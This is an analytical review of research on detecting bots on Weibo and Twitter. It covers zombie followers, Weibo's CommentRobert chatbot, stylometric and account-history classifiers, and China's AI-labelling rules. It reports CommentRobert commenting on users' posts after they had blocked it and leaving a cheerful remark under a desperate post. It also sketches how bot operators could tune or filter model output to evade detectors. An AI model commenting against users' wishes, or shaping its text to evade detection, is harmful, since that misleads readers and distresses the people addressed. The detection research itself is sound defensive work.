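A rule based on counts would catch the Love Shopping group immediately. Another easy case was a group of about 200,000 accounts following 24 antique dealers. Of these accounts, 96% had no followers, 86% had registered in the same two months and 96% had never posted. The Sydney Coupon accounts were more elaborate. They followed each other as well as their customers, and typically followed as many accounts as Weibo allowed. The average account in the Chinese medicine group had counts that are common among real people, and the group could be detected only from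 the overlap between its customers' followers.

Zhang and Lu checked 100 randomly chosen suspects by hand and judged 95 to be fake and five legitimate. Of the fakes, Weibo had already suspended 13, and another 14 were hijacked accounts, which may contain years of a real person's posts. At that rate, about 600,000 of the 11.90 million suspects would be legitimate, though with a sample this small the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 260,000 to 1.3 million.

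The check doesn't measure how many fakes the method missed. A seller who supplies each zombie to only one customer, or splits the stock into small lots, creates no near-duplicates. A customer with many real followers won't be a near-duplicate either.

Some of the largest groups may also have an innocent explanation. The biggest, with 3.49 million accounts, followed two accounts called Weibo Assistant, and several others followed the accounts of phone companies. If a sign-up page or a phone promotion made new users follow such accounts automatically, real people would produce the same overlap. Many of them would never have posted, so a person checking their pages could easily take them for zombies too. Zhang and Lu do not discuss this.

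### Little evidence since

Nobody outside Weibo can repeat the study in the same way, because the site has blocked that kind of random sampling. Tencent Weibo no longer exists. There is little evidence from 2025 and 2026 on how many Weibo followers are fake, and the 4.56% describes the site only as it was in 2011.

Weibo still acts against automated activity. On 18 August 2026 it announced that it would remove likes by scripts and black-market accounts from the totals it displays (IT之家, 2026), but this measure does not cover followers. In an article translated by Cowhig (2026), Zhuang Rongwen, a senior propaganda official, wrote that regulators had acted against 170 million accounts between 2021 and 2025. That total includes accounts that broke any law or regulation, so it is not a count of zombies.

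### People who only read

In May 2011, an engineer wrote a program to count the zombies following Sina Weibo's ten most popular users. It classed followers as zombies if they never interacted with the people they followed, and found that zombies made up 17% of followers on average. This method would also count real people who read posts without interacting.

Fu and Chau (2013), in *Reality Check for the Chinese Microblog Space*, drew a random sample of 29,998 Weibo accounts and found that 57.4% had empty timelines. Of the rest, 86.9% wrote no original post in a week, so only about 6% of the whole sample wrote anything of their own that week.

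A detector that flagged every empty account as a zombie would have a precision of about 8% (4.56 / 57.4) if all the fakes that Zhang and Lu found had empty timelines. The two samples are separate and Zhang and Lu certainly missed some fakes, but even five times as many would raise the precision to only 40%. Many of the other empty accounts probably belonged to people who had signed up and lost interest. Sina said in 2013 that about 10% of Weibo's users logged on each day. ChinaFile's *‘Zombies’ and ‘Reincarnation’* offered zombies as part of the explanation, but abandoned accounts would also lower that share.

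Count-based rules are especially likely to flag new users wrongly. Someone who joined yesterday, followed 30 accounts and has one follower gets a DABot ratio of 0.03, lower than the basic zombie's 0.05. Checking whom they follow can help to clear them, since CatchSync gives a low excess to a silent reader with varied interests. But in the made-up network above, a newcomer who follows 20 celebrities, all in the same rare cell, has an excess of 0.99, higher than the zombie's. Spreading the celebrities evenly over four equally rare cells lowers it to 0.24.

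Some real people also sell their follows. In *Pay Me and I'll Follow You*, Liu, Liu and colleagues call them "volowers", for voluntary followers, and point out that most earlier detectors assumed a bought follow came from a fake or hijacked account. A volower has a real profile and real posts, so the account's features give little reason for suspicion. Overlapping follower lists might still expose the sale, but a detector that labelled the volower a bot would be wrong.

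## Language-model bots that comment on Weibo posts

In December 2023, some Weibo users with small followings received comments from a popular verified account that they had never dealt with. It was 评论罗伯特, or CommentRobert, a chatbot launched by Weibo itself, as Global Voices' *Weibo introduces an AI ‘Comment Robot’ to boost engagement* recounts. (罗伯特 is the Chinese spelling of "Robert" and sounds like "robot".)

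Unlike zombie followers, which write almost nothing, CommentRobert comments constantly. Its profile would mislead most of the account-based detectors, because it has a verification badge and had 1.7 million followers by June 2025. A detector is more likely to identify it from its comments. In *Linguistic Differences between AI and Human Comments in Weibo*, presented in August 2025, Li and Zhang measured 34 traits of writing style in single comments. Their classifier reached an F1 of 0.918, close to RoBERTa's 0.934, but they tested it only on bots that Weibo had publicly identified.

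### What CommentRobert writes

Weibo apologized in January 2024 for the confusion and said the bot was meant to get ordinary users to post more. It also said the bot would now comment only on its followers' posts, but Global Voices found users complaining that it still commented on their posts after they had blocked it. INFORMS's *Research Finds AI-Powered Bots Increase Social Media Post Engagement* (2025) describes a study in which other people were more likely to engage with a post that had a bot comment, but users did not post more overall.

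Bot comments can also distort account features. When CommentRobert comments on a post, it raises the posting account's average number of comments per post, which is one of DABot's features, even if no person has read the post.

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Is AI mingling or bullying me?*, analysed 3,946 exchanges with the bot from 2024, which users had submitted to an account called the Robert Victims Alliance. The bot's comments were mostly gentle and playful, and used plenty of current internet slang. Perspective, a program that detects toxic comments, gave them low toxicity scores on average. It missed some hurtful ones because the harm came from making a cheerful remark on a desperate post. A bot detector that reads only the comment also lacks the context of the post. The exchanges are a poor sample of the bot's everyday output, since people mainly send in what amused or upset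 them.

*A Large-Scale Dataset of Interactions Between Weibo Users and Platform-Empowered LLM Agent* (Gu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger public dataset, with 557,645 interactions with 304,400 users over 17 months, fewer than two per user on average. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a consultancy's summary of the paper, 81.1% of the users were women, and more than 30% of the intensive interactions were between 10 pm and midnight. Occasional users mostly asked for information or summaries, while the heaviest users shared their feelings and gave the bot nicknames.

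According to the same summary, the bot's comments were most often 10 to 20 words long, while human comments were most often 1 to 10. More than 90% of the bot's comments had at most two emoji. Differences in length and emoji use could both help a detector. But every post in the dataset mentions @CommentRobert, so the dataset covers only comments that users asked for, which Li and Zhang found easier to detect than unrequested ones.

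### Comments from bots that Weibo had disclosed

Li and Zhang started with a list of accounts that Weibo had disclosed as LLM-driven bots. They searched for the bots' names in posts from January to December 2024 and dropped duplicates, irrelevant posts and posts with fewer than 10 or more than 500 characters. That left 404,581 posts. They then removed suspicious accounts, such as those that interacted with bots extremely often, which left 212,905 posts.

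They then collected the comments under these posts and removed duplicates and empty phrases such as "repost". This left 417,361 human comments and 46,021 AI comments, so about one in ten came from a disclosed bot. They excluded replies to other comments because people answering a known bot might have affected the results. They also replaced user names, links and pictures with the placeholders <user>, <url> and <picture>.

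There are two kinds of AI comments. Triggered comments answer posts that mention the bot, and voluntary comments appear under posts unrelated to it. For training and testing, the researchers drew 18,337 comments of each kind, along with human comments. They report 33,674 human comments, but their results imply equal numbers of human and AI comments, so the correct figure is probably 36,674.

Identifying AI comments by account is more reliable than asking people to guess which comments a model wrote. The human labels are less certain, because any comment that doesn't come from a disclosed bot counts as human. An undisclosed bot that escaped the filter for suspicious accounts would be labeled human.

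### Thirty-four measures of style

Li and Zhang used five groups of stylometric features, which are measurable traits of writing style such as sentence length or the share of punctuation marks. The Chinese examples in the table are typical of each group but may not come from Li and Zhang's word lists.

| Group | Features | Chinese examples |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical structure (10) | Number of characters, Chinese characters, words and sentences; mean and standard deviation of words per sentence, Chinese characters per word and Chinese characters per sentence | 人生 ("life") is one word of two characters |
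| Pragmatic style (5) | Stop words (very common words with little meaning of their own), negations, assertive words, degree adverbs, particles that set the tone of a sentence | 的 (a grammatical particle), 不 ("not"), 觉得 ("think"), 非常 ("very"), 吧 (softens a suggestion) |
| Readability (4) | Errors, rare characters, transitional words, adverbs and conjunctions | 在 typed for 再, which sounds the same; 但是 ("but") |
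| Symbols (7) | Spaces, all punctuation, common punctuation, uncommon punctuation, numbers, emoji, placeholders | ，！。？： are the common marks |
| Sentiment (8) | Overall score; words of happiness, affection, anger, sadness, fear, disgust and surprise | 喜欢 ("like"), 难过 ("sad") |

Like DABot, this method is feature-based, but its features describe a single comment instead of an account. It needs no profile or posting history, so it can classify an account that has commented only once.

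Three comments printed in the study illustrate these numbers. One user asked which Weibo friend was the best match for them, and a bot named a friend, compared the pair to melting polar ice and urged the user to get in touch. Another user wondered why relationships between people end so suddenly. A bot answered that life is like a bus ride, with people getting on and off, and a person wrote about longing for an earlier time.

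| | Triggered AI comment | Voluntary AI comment | Human comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese characters | 36 | 26 | 50 |
| Sentences | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Chinese characters per sentence | 12 | 26 | 25 |
| Punctuation marks | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Exclamation marks | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Placeholders | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The voluntary comment is much closer to the human comment than to the triggered one in sentence length and use of exclamation marks. The triggered comment also follows a template. Like the first, a second bot comment on the same matchmaking question declares a perfect match (最配), praises the pair and ends by urging contact, using the particle 吧 and an exclamation mark.

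Across the whole dataset, AI comments were generally longer than human ones and had more stop words, fewer errors and more words of affection. Human comments varied more. Most had no errors, but a distinct group had many, perhaps because slang and deliberate misspellings count as errors. Some people used no punctuation, some a normal amount and some far too much, while AI comments clustered around a normal amount. Typical AI words included "think", "absolutely", "definitely" and "certainly". People used more emoji and mentioned other users more often than the AI did.

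The bots also usually commented sooner after a post appeared, though some waited, apparently to look more human. The 34 features don't include this delay, so adding it might improve detection with little extra effort.

### A classifier that compares features with each other

Li and Zhang first standardize the features, as Wan and colleagues did with follower counts. Extreme values are a smaller problem here because Weibo posts and comments are short. More than 70% of the comments had at most 60 characters.

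The features then go through a self-attention layer, which lets the network interpret each feature in light of the others. Twelve stop words are normal in a comment of 60 characters but a lot in one of 20. In the standard form of self-attention, each feature i has three vectors: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The weight that feature i gives to feature j is

aᵢⱼ = e^(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ e^(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

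where d is the length of the query and key vectors and m runs over all the features. The new version of feature i is the weighted sum Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ. Suppose the exponent for stop words is 2 with character count, 1 with stop words themselves and 0 with the other 32 features. Character count then gets about 18% of the weight, and each of the 32 gets about 2%.

The weighted features go to a multilayer perceptron with layers of 256 and 128 units, which classifies the comment as AI-written or not. Unlike DABot's convolutions and GRUs, self-attention doesn't depend on the order of the features.

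### Close to RoBERTa, with much less training

The researchers trained on 80% of the balanced set and tested on the rest. Split evenly, the test set has about 7,335 comments each from AI and humans. The last two columns of the table are calculated from these totals and should be correct to within about ten comments.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Training time (seconds) | AI comments missed | Human comments wrongly flagged |
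|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 70.8 | 78.8 | 57.0 | 66.1 | 1.6 | 3,154 | 1,125 |
| Nearest neighbours | 58.1 | 54.5 | 96.9 | 69.8 | 115.7 | 227 | 5,934 |
| Random forest | 56.9 | 95.8 | 14.4 | 25.0 | 94.0 | 6,279 | 46 |
| Naive Bayes | 58.4 | 56.3 | 75.0 | 64.3 | 0.3 | 1,834 | 4,270 |
| RoBERTa | 93.1 | 90.2 | 96.8 | 93.4 | 663.1 | 235 | 771 |
| Stylometric, no attention | 90.6 | 89.8 | 91.7 | 90.7 | 23.0 | 609 | 764 |
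| Stylometric, with attention | 91.7 | 91.1 | 92.5 | 91.8 | 31.2 | 550 | 663 |

RoBERTa makes about 200 fewer errors than the full stylometric classifier. It misses 315 fewer AI comments but wrongly flags 108 more human ones, so the stylometric classifier may be the better choice where false alarms matter most, especially when AI comments are rare. Adding self-attention reduced the errors by about 160.

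RoBERTa took 11 minutes to train, which is hardly a burden for a platform or a university. The stylometric classifier trained in about a twentieth of that time. The difference was smaller in testing, where RoBERTa took 8.4 seconds and the stylometric classifier took 4.9.

Li and Zhang's published training time probably excludes some of the processing. They report 20 passes through the training data, which works out to 1.6 seconds per pass through about 58,700 comments. Testing took three times as long for a single pass through a quarter as many comments. One explanation is that the testing time includes calculating the 34 features and the training time does not.

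The first four classifiers in the table used word frequencies instead of the stylometric features. Their input was TF-IDF, which gives more weight to words that are common in one comment but rare elsewhere:

weight = (times the word appears in the comment) × ln(N / n)

Here N is the number of comments and n is the number that contain the word. In a training set of 58,700 comments, a word that appears in half of them gets a factor of 0.7, and a word that appears in 100 comments gets 6.4.

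Flagging every comment in this test set would give an F1 of 66.7. Only nearest neighbours beats that, by flagging 89% of all comments. The random forest flags only about 1,100 comments and is nearly always right about them, but it misses six out of seven AI comments. Short comments contain few words, and most of those words appear in few other comments, so a tree that tests one word at a time often finds no word that helps classify the comment.

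These results are weak evidence for the stylometric classifier's design, because the older algorithms had different input. The study does not include a random forest trained on the 34 features, which would have been a fairer comparison. When DABot was tested against classifiers that used the same features, the random forest was less than one percentage point behind DABot's elaborate network.

Li and Zhang ranked the features by their average attention weight. Affection, happiness and surprise came first, followed by the numbers of sentences, words and characters. Symbols ranked lower, although an earlier study of English tweets had found that punctuation was a key marker. Attention weights are a rough guide to importance, because several features measure nearly the same thing and a heavily weighted feature can still have little influence on the perceptron's output. Removing one group of features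 at a time and retraining, as Wu and colleagues did with DABot, would have been more informative.

### Which AI comments it misses

The classifier missed 5.26% of the triggered comments and 11.94% of the voluntary ones. Many triggered comments answer a standard request, such as the matchmaking question, and resemble each other. Voluntary comments respond to whatever the user happened to write and are closer to human comments in style. (The two rates average 8.6%, while the recall in the table implies 7.5%, so they may come from a different training run.)

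Unprompted comments matter more for detection than those users request, because an operator who wants to influence a discussion won't wait for users to call the bot. Users who call a bot also know that they are talking to one.

Li and Zhang also compared the four types of bot with more than 100 comments in the test data:

| Type of bot | Accounts | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Weibo's official reply bots | 2 | 3,329 |
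| Functional bots (for example, personality tests and account ratings) | 4 | 1,789 |
| Imitators of fictional characters | 90 | 1,123 |
| Blogger assistants | 115 | 117 |

Recall was highest for functional bots, which do narrow tasks in a fixed style. It was lowest for blogger assistants, which answer comments on a blogger's behalf in a personalized style. If each assistant sounds like its own blogger, the classifier has no common assistant style to learn. The dataset also leaves out replies to comments, which are these assistants' main job. This may explain why it has only about one comment per account. A recall based on 117 comments could easily be off by several percentage points.

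Six accounts wrote 5,118 of the AI comments in the test set, about 70% of the total. The researchers split the data by comment, so the same accounts almost certainly appear in the training set too. The classifier may partly have learned how those six bots write, so its F1 of 0.918 is weak evidence that it can detect bots missing from its training data. Splitting the data by account, with all of an account's comments in either the training set or the test set, would have measured how well it detects new bots.

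The month-by-month test has a similar weakness. The researchers calculated accuracy and F1 for each month with more than 50 test comments. Both were lower in the early months of 2024, which they attribute to having too few training examples of the bots' early style. Results were stable from July onwards, even though more organizations were launching improved bots.

This result is encouraging, but the classifier was trained on comments from the whole year, including the month it was tested on. The researchers could have measured how well it detects comments from new language models by training it on comments from January to June and testing it on those from July to December. They acknowledge that the features will need updating as language models change.

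### Bots that have a reason to hide

The operators of the disclosed bots in this study had little reason to disguise the bots' style. CommentRobert is openly an AI, and many of its users enjoy that. The operator of an undisclosed bot has a strong reason to avoid "absolutely", "definitely" and a friendly exclamation mark at the end of a comment.

Language models also write far better now than they did in 2024 and follow style instructions more closely. An operator can ask for comments of under 15 characters with no final punctuation, little affection and an occasional wrong character, which changes several of the stylometric features at once. Operators know what to change because researchers have published the features on which AI comments differed most from human ones.

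Even without better instructions, an operator could filter the bot's output to evade detection. If 11.94% of voluntary comments get past the classifier, generating about eight candidates per post will produce one that does, on average. The operator would need a similar classifier to identify it, but training one takes half a minute once the features are ready.

Very short comments are a problem for any text-based method. Global Voices quotes a case where CommentRobert wrote only 好好好 ("good good good") under a post in which a user wrote of being dead and buried. The comment is three Chinese characters with no punctuation, errors or emoji, and it would have the same features if a person had typed it. Its tone was badly wrong for the post, but none of the 34 features compares a comment with the post.

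Combining several comments from one account should make detection more accurate. The classifier wrongly flags about 9% of human comments. If it flagged an account when at least three of five comments looked AI-written, and its errors were independent, it would catch 98.6% of accounts that post voluntary AI comments and wrongly flag 0.6% of people. But the errors are probably not independent. Someone who always writes warm, careful, correctly punctuated comments could be flagged repeatedly, and a bot with a convincing style could evade detection every time.

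### What the labelling rules change

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) have required labels on AI-generated text, as well as images, audio and video, since 1 September 2025. Companies that provide AI services must add a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata, which names the provider and gives the content a number. The accompanying national standard allows the letters "AI" as ordinary text or superscript, according to Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025). Users who publish AI-generated content must declare it.

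Platforms such as Weibo have to check what users upload and add one of three notices:

| What the platform finds | Notice to readers |
|---|---|
| A hidden label in the metadata | The content is AI-generated |
| No hidden label, but the user declares AI content | The content may be AI-generated |
| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of AI | The content is suspected of being AI-generated |

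Hidden labels are of little use for comments because text pasted into a comment box, unlike an image file, has no header to hold metadata. The rules forbid a bot's operator from deleting the visible label or failing to declare that a comment is AI-generated, but if the operator does both, Weibo can only look for traces in the text or in the account's behaviour.

A stylometric classifier could look for such traces, but its error rate is too high for automatic notices. Wrongly flagging 9% of 63 million daily comments would put a notice on more than 5 million human comments a day.

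Operators can also get unlabelled text legally. Under the rules, an AI provider may supply it to a user who asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling it, as long as the provider keeps records for at least six months. Those records might help the authorities trace a bot, but researchers outside the company can't see them. Operators who run a freely downloadable model on their own computers don't need a provider.

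The authorities have enforced the rules on a large scale. Li's *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin* (2026) reported in February that platforms had been ordered to remove more than 13,000 accounts and 543,000 unlabeled items. The OECD's May entry, *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026), gives a higher figure for accounts and mentions AI-generated videos in particular. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported in September that a broader campaign had removed 5.61 million items and penalized 49,000 accounts. These totals cover many platforms and kinds of content, so they don't indicate how many Weibo comments come from undisclosed bots.

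Li (2026) reports in *Platforms tighten rules on AI-generated content* that by March 2026 Weibo had upgraded its AI detection, removed content, suspended accounts and asked users to label content they generate with AI. Xiaohongshu, another platform, went further and banned accounts run entirely by AI tools. The improvements that Xinhua listed in September for Weibo and other platforms mainly concern altered faces, cloned voices and known violations, so they help little with short text comments.

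Disclosed AI accounts are still active in Weibo's comment sections. 钛媒体's *为了在评论区里找个活人，人类对AI宣战了* reports that on 30 October 2026 the comedian Pang Bo finally found the button to block one of them, deep in the settings.

The labels give researchers new training data because they mark AI-generated text from far more accounts than are on Weibo's list of disclosed bots. But these examples come from people and companies that follow the rules, and a missing label doesn't mean a person wrote the text. Researchers also have to delete the labels before training. Otherwise a classifier could score almost perfectly by detecting the letters "AI" and then miss every bot whose operator had removed them.

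## Accounts written entirely by language models: does account history still help?

A language model can write an account's name, description and all of its posts. A detector can look for traces of the model in the text, or use information the model doesn't write, such as the date the account opened. Three studies test these options, all on English-language accounts from Twitter or Reddit.

There seems to be no public dataset of undisclosed Weibo accounts written entirely by a language model. Gu and colleagues collected interactions with CommentRobert, a bot that Weibo runs openly, and Li and Zhang classified single comments. *TRACE-Bot* lists a Weibo dataset as future work.

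Such accounts exist on other Chinese platforms. In March 2026, Xiaohongshu (RedNote) said it had found accounts in AI "hosting" mode (Li, 2026, *RedNote targets AI-run accounts with new governance rules*). Software writes and publishes their posts and also generates comments, private messages and group chats. Jiemian reported in August that Xiaohongshu now asks accounts that present an AI virtual person to say so on their profiles.

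Ferrara warned in *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT* (2023) that detectors relying on linguistic patterns might struggle with text written by language models. The first measured effect was small. In *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023), Li, Yang and Zhao tested two older detectors on accounts from Chirper, a social network where ChatGPT ran every account, and the detectors' F1 scores fell by only 0.049 and 0.028.

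### BotSim-24: bots with human habits and no past

Releasing disguised bots on a real network would be unethical, so Qiao, Li and colleagues (2024) simulated them in *BotSim*. They collected a year of posts and comments from six news forums on Reddit. Five annotators checked each account, and the researchers kept the 1,907 that all five judged human.

The researchers then used GPT-4o-mini to run 1,000 bots in a copy of these forums. The bots' task was to spread false stories about the war in Ukraine, the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and US politics, mixed in with posts about other news. The researchers gave the model statistics on real users' activity so that the bots' numbers would look normal.

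They trained and tested eleven detectors on the resulting dataset, BotSim-24, and on five Twitter datasets. The table gives some of the accuracy results. Cresci-15 contains the fake followers from *Fame for sale*, and TwiBot-20 contains a wider range of older bots.

| Input and classifier | Cresci-15 | TwiBot-20 | BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (always the more common label) | 63.2 | 55.7 | 65.6 |
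| Metadata, AdaBoost | 95.9 | 85.7 | 77.5 |
| Metadata, random forest | 97.0 | 85.0 | 75.7 |
| Text, recurrent network | 96.2 | 71.3 | 50.8 |
| Metadata and text, RoBERTa | 95.1 | 85.1 | 67.6 |
| Links between accounts, BotRGCN | 98.5 | 86.8 | 89.9 |

AdaBoost beat the first row by 30 points on TwiBot-20 but by only 12 on BotSim-24. The text classifier did no better than chance. The detector that combined text and metadata scored lower than AdaBoost on metadata alone, though it also used a different algorithm. These detectors were trained on BotSim-24's own bots, so unfamiliar data alone doesn't explain the low scores.

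BotRGCN did well largely because no human in the simulation ever replied to a bot. The human posts were recordings, and a classifier can recognize bots by the absence of links from humans. Qiao and colleagues tested this by reversing some of the links at random, and performance fell at first. In a TwiBot-20 sample with the same numbers of bots and humans, 14.7% of the links ran from a human to a bot.

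BotSim-24 is a poor test of account history, because its bots have almost none. Reddit shows when an account opened and how much "karma" it has earned, which depends largely on other users' votes. The simulation could not generate realistic values for either, so the researchers left both out. The ten remaining metadata features were the length of the name, the numbers of posts, comments and forums, and ratios between these numbers. The model had planned nearly all of these to match those of real users.

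### TRACE-Bot: posts added little to the profile

TRACE-Bot, from April 2026, combines three kinds of input. One is the account's profile, which includes the name, description, creation date, counts and settings. GPT-2, an early language model, turns the profile's text into a vector.

The second is a string of letters for the account's actions: O for an original post, R for a repost and P for a reply. The program compresses this string. A hundred reposts in a row shrink to about a dozen bytes, while a hundred letters in an unpredictable order need at least 20 bytes on average. A small compressed size therefore indicates repetitive behaviour.

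The third input comes from the text of the posts. Two existing detectors of machine-written text, Fast-DetectGPT and GLTR, score each post by how predictable its words are to a language model, since models tend to produce more predictable text than people do. TRACE-Bot uses the average, spread and extremes of these scores for each account. A small neural network then combines the three inputs.

The study tested TRACE-Bot on two datasets, BotSim-24 and Fox8-23. Fox8-23 has 1,140 human accounts and 1,140 Twitter bots whose posts had revealed that a language model was writing them. The table converts the published accuracies into errors. For BotSim-24, the published figures fit a test set of 200 bots and 200 humans.

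| Input | Errors on Fox8-23 (of 456) | Errors on BotSim-24 (of 400) |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 7 | 10 |
| Profile only | 7 | 4 |
| Action string only | 54 | 180 |
| Machine-text scores only | 81 | 82 |
| Action string and machine-text scores | 33 | 87 |
| CACL (best of the eleven other detectors) | 9 | 12 |

The full system correctly classified only two more accounts on each dataset than CACL, a detector that uses links between accounts. With the profile alone, the system did as well as with all three inputs on Fox8-23 and slightly better on BotSim-24. Without the profile, it made 33 errors on Fox8-23 and 87 on BotSim-24.

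This support for account data may be weaker than it looks, because a classifier could use a shortcut in each dataset. Fox8-23's human accounts come from collections published between 2017 and 2019. Any account in the dataset that opened later must be a bot, so the opening date alone would identify it. The study doesn't report how much the date contributed.

BotSim-24 doesn't include the dates when accounts were opened, so account age can't explain why profile features worked well there. Qiao and colleagues' best metadata classifier misclassified 22.5% of the accounts. Their metadata included the length of the name but not its text, while TRACE-Bot used the text of both the name and the description. A thousand names and descriptions written by one model may resemble each other. If they do, TRACE-Bot's result is evidence for text features, but those of the profile rather than the posts.

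The study also reverses the counts for BotSim-24, listing 1,000 humans and 1,906 bots. If the researchers swapped the labels too, their precision and recall for BotSim-24 measure how well TRACE-Bot finds humans. Swapping the labels would not change the number of errors.

### Twenty-four history features against twelve content features

*Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection*, from June 2026, makes the most direct comparison. Its data are 2,432 Twitter accounts from 2017–18, of which people had labelled 1,045 as bots. The 24 history features fall into five groups:

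- **Age (5):** the account's age and daily averages, such as posts or new followers per day.
- **Follows (5):** the numbers of followers and accounts followed, their ratio, and how many users' lists include the account.
- **Profile (6):** whether the account has a description, a picture of its own, a verification badge and so on.
- **Name (7):** length, share of digits and similar traits.
- **Likes (1):** the number of posts divided by the number of likes the account has given.

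The label "history" is too broad, since it includes the account's name and description, which an operator can fill in within a minute. The 12 content features are simple counts, such as length and number of links, taken from the account's description and a single post.

The study trained a random forest on each set and on both together. The AUCs in the table are averages over five rounds, each with a different fifth of the accounts as the test set. The errors come from a separate test on 730 accounts.

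| Features | AUC | Bots missed (of 314) | Humans wrongly flagged (of 416) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content (12) | 0.830 | 101 | 54 |
| History (24) | 0.977 | 37 | 14 |
| Both (36) | 0.981 | 32 | 9 |

History features alone did almost as well as both sets together. The twelve most important features in the combined classifier were all history features, and the account's age ranked first. But no single group of features was essential. Removing all five age features reduced the AUC only from 0.981 to 0.971.

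The study then reworded the bots' posts to look more human and tested the same classifiers again. The content classifier's AUC fell from 0.842 to 0.785, and in a harsher simulation to 0.466, slightly worse than guessing. The history classifier's AUC had to stay at 0.981, because none of its features depends on what a post says. The combined classifier gave a more useful result, with its F1 falling only from 0.932 to 0.927.

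No language model did the rewording, and the accounts predate ChatGPT by several years. The experiment therefore tests what happens when text features stop working, but not whether operators who use language models leave their accounts' histories unchanged.

The humans in the sample were also unusual. About 46% had a verification badge, compared with 1% of the bots. The average logarithms of follower counts correspond to about 9,800 followers for a typical human and 175 for a typical bot. An ordinary person with 40 followers and no badge would look more like the bots, so these humans were easier to tell from bots than ordinary users would be.

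### Why text did better on Weibo

In the MisBot study, classifiers that used posts were about seven percentage points more accurate than the best one that used account attributes. The Twitter study found the opposite, but the two studies differ in almost every important respect.

The Weibo and Twitter studies used different kinds of accounts. Wan and colleagues took both bots and humans from a random sample of Weibo, where many real people have few followers and no badge. The same count can also suggest a bot on one platform and a human on another. A typical bot in the Twitter study followed only 18 accounts, while a typical human followed about 400. Zombie followers on Weibo often follow hundreds, so a classifier trained on the Twitter data could misclassify them as human.

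The choice of features favoured text in MisBot and account attributes in the Twitter study. MisBot compared seven attributes, which didn't include the account's age, with encoder vectors for five posts. The Twitter study compared 24 attributes with a dozen counts from a description and one post. Missing age data may explain part of MisBot's weak result for attributes, but probably not most of it, since the Twitter classifier did well even without age.

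Each study's labels could also have favored the approach that performed better. MisBot's annotators judged accounts mainly by their posts, while the Twitter annotators reviewed profiles. Neither study compared the two approaches on accounts known to be run by language models.

### Better text classifiers can find some of these bots

Text classifiers can perform better than the weak ones in BotSim-24 and the history study. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2026) argues that older methods based on metadata and networks fail against sophisticated AI-driven bots, and that closer analysis of the text may work better.

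Researchers trained classifiers on imitations of real people. Two language models wrote messages in place of Reddit and Telegram users in existing discussions, guided by a summary of each user's past messages and, in half of the cases, some of the messages themselves. This produced 263,594 pairs of one real and one generated message in 17 languages. The researchers never divided a user's messages between the training and test data, so the classifiers could not succeed by recognizing people they had been trained on.

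| Classifier for single messages | AUC on imitations | AUC on Fox8-23 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.681 | 0.543 |
| Hand-built linguistic features | 0.858 | 0.602 |
| Fine-tuned multilingual BERT | 0.961 | 0.720 |
| Fine-tuned Gemma 3 | 0.964 | 0.722 |

All four methods did worse on posts from real bots than on the imitations. Performance dropped most with the hand-built features, which suggests that stylometric classifiers like Li and Zhang's may do poorly on bots from outside their training data.

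An AUC of 0.72 is too low for judging single posts, but Trokhymovych and colleagues also averaged the scores of each account's posts. The benchmark site Wizwand lists their AUC on whole accounts from Fox8-23 as 0.989. The classifiers were not trained on Fox8-23, so they could not have learned its shortcuts.

Such a large improvement from averaging is plausible. Suppose that scores for bot posts and human posts follow bell curves of equal width, and that errors on different posts are independent. The AUC for an average of n posts is then

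AUCₙ = Φ(√n × Φ⁻¹(AUC₁))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Starting from 0.72, five posts give 0.90 and sixteen give 0.99. Accounts in Fox8-23 have about 160 posts each, so averaging could work well even if the errors are far from independent.

However, averaging requires several posts from the same account, so it can't be used on zombie followers that never post. In the news events Lu and colleagues studied, most bots posted only once per event, and a classifier given a single post from each account would still have an AUC of about 0.72.

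### Is a history expensive to fake?

The case for account history is that it is harder to fake than text. A language model can write or reword a thousand posts for almost nothing, but an operator can't change the date on which the platform registered an account, and building up years of posts and followers takes time. As text becomes less reliable, a detector should therefore give more weight to facts that are slow or expensive to change, as *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* recommends.

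Account history may not help if an operator buys or steals an account, because the whole history, including the opening date, comes with it. Zhang and Lu found hijacked accounts among Weibo's fake followers as early as 2011. According to the history study itself, its features don't solve this problem.

Operators can also open accounts years before using them, and a language model makes it easy to keep thousands of them active with harmless posts in the meantime. Counts such as followers and posts are easier to change than the opening date. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (2026) describes bots trained specifically to evade a random forest that used follower counts, following counts and posting frequency.

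Checking account history is probably more effective against bulk reposting and follower sales than against a few carefully run accounts, because larger operations need more old accounts. A campaign that uses 10,000 accounts once each needs 10,000 old ones, which is expensive even at a modest price per account, while an operator who wants twenty convincing commentators needs only twenty. Recent public figures on the price and supply of old Weibo accounts would help settle this, but they are hard to find.

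A sudden change may still reveal a bought account. Suppose that its first owner published 3,000 posts in ten years, or 0.82 a day, and the new operator publishes 200 in six weeks, or 4.8 a day. The lifetime average rises only to 0.87, which would hardly affect a classifier's result, but comparing the last six weeks with the years before shows a nearly sixfold increase. The history study suggests looking for such breaks but did not test the idea.

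This method would produce false alarms, because real people also start posting more when they lose a job or become fans of a new pop group. A careful operator could keep to the account's old pace and even its old style, since Trokhymovych and colleagues showed that a model can use a person's past messages to write new ones. A change of subject is harder to avoid if the operator bought the account to promote something.

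### Which history features Weibo shows

Most of the history features have a counterpart on Weibo:

| Twitter feature | What an outsider can get on Weibo | Likely to carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Account age, posts and followers per day | Opening date (from some crawlers) and current counts | Yes |
| Followers, accounts followed and their ratio | Both counts on the profile | Yes, after retraining |
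| Number of lists that include the account | No equivalent in the datasets described above | No |
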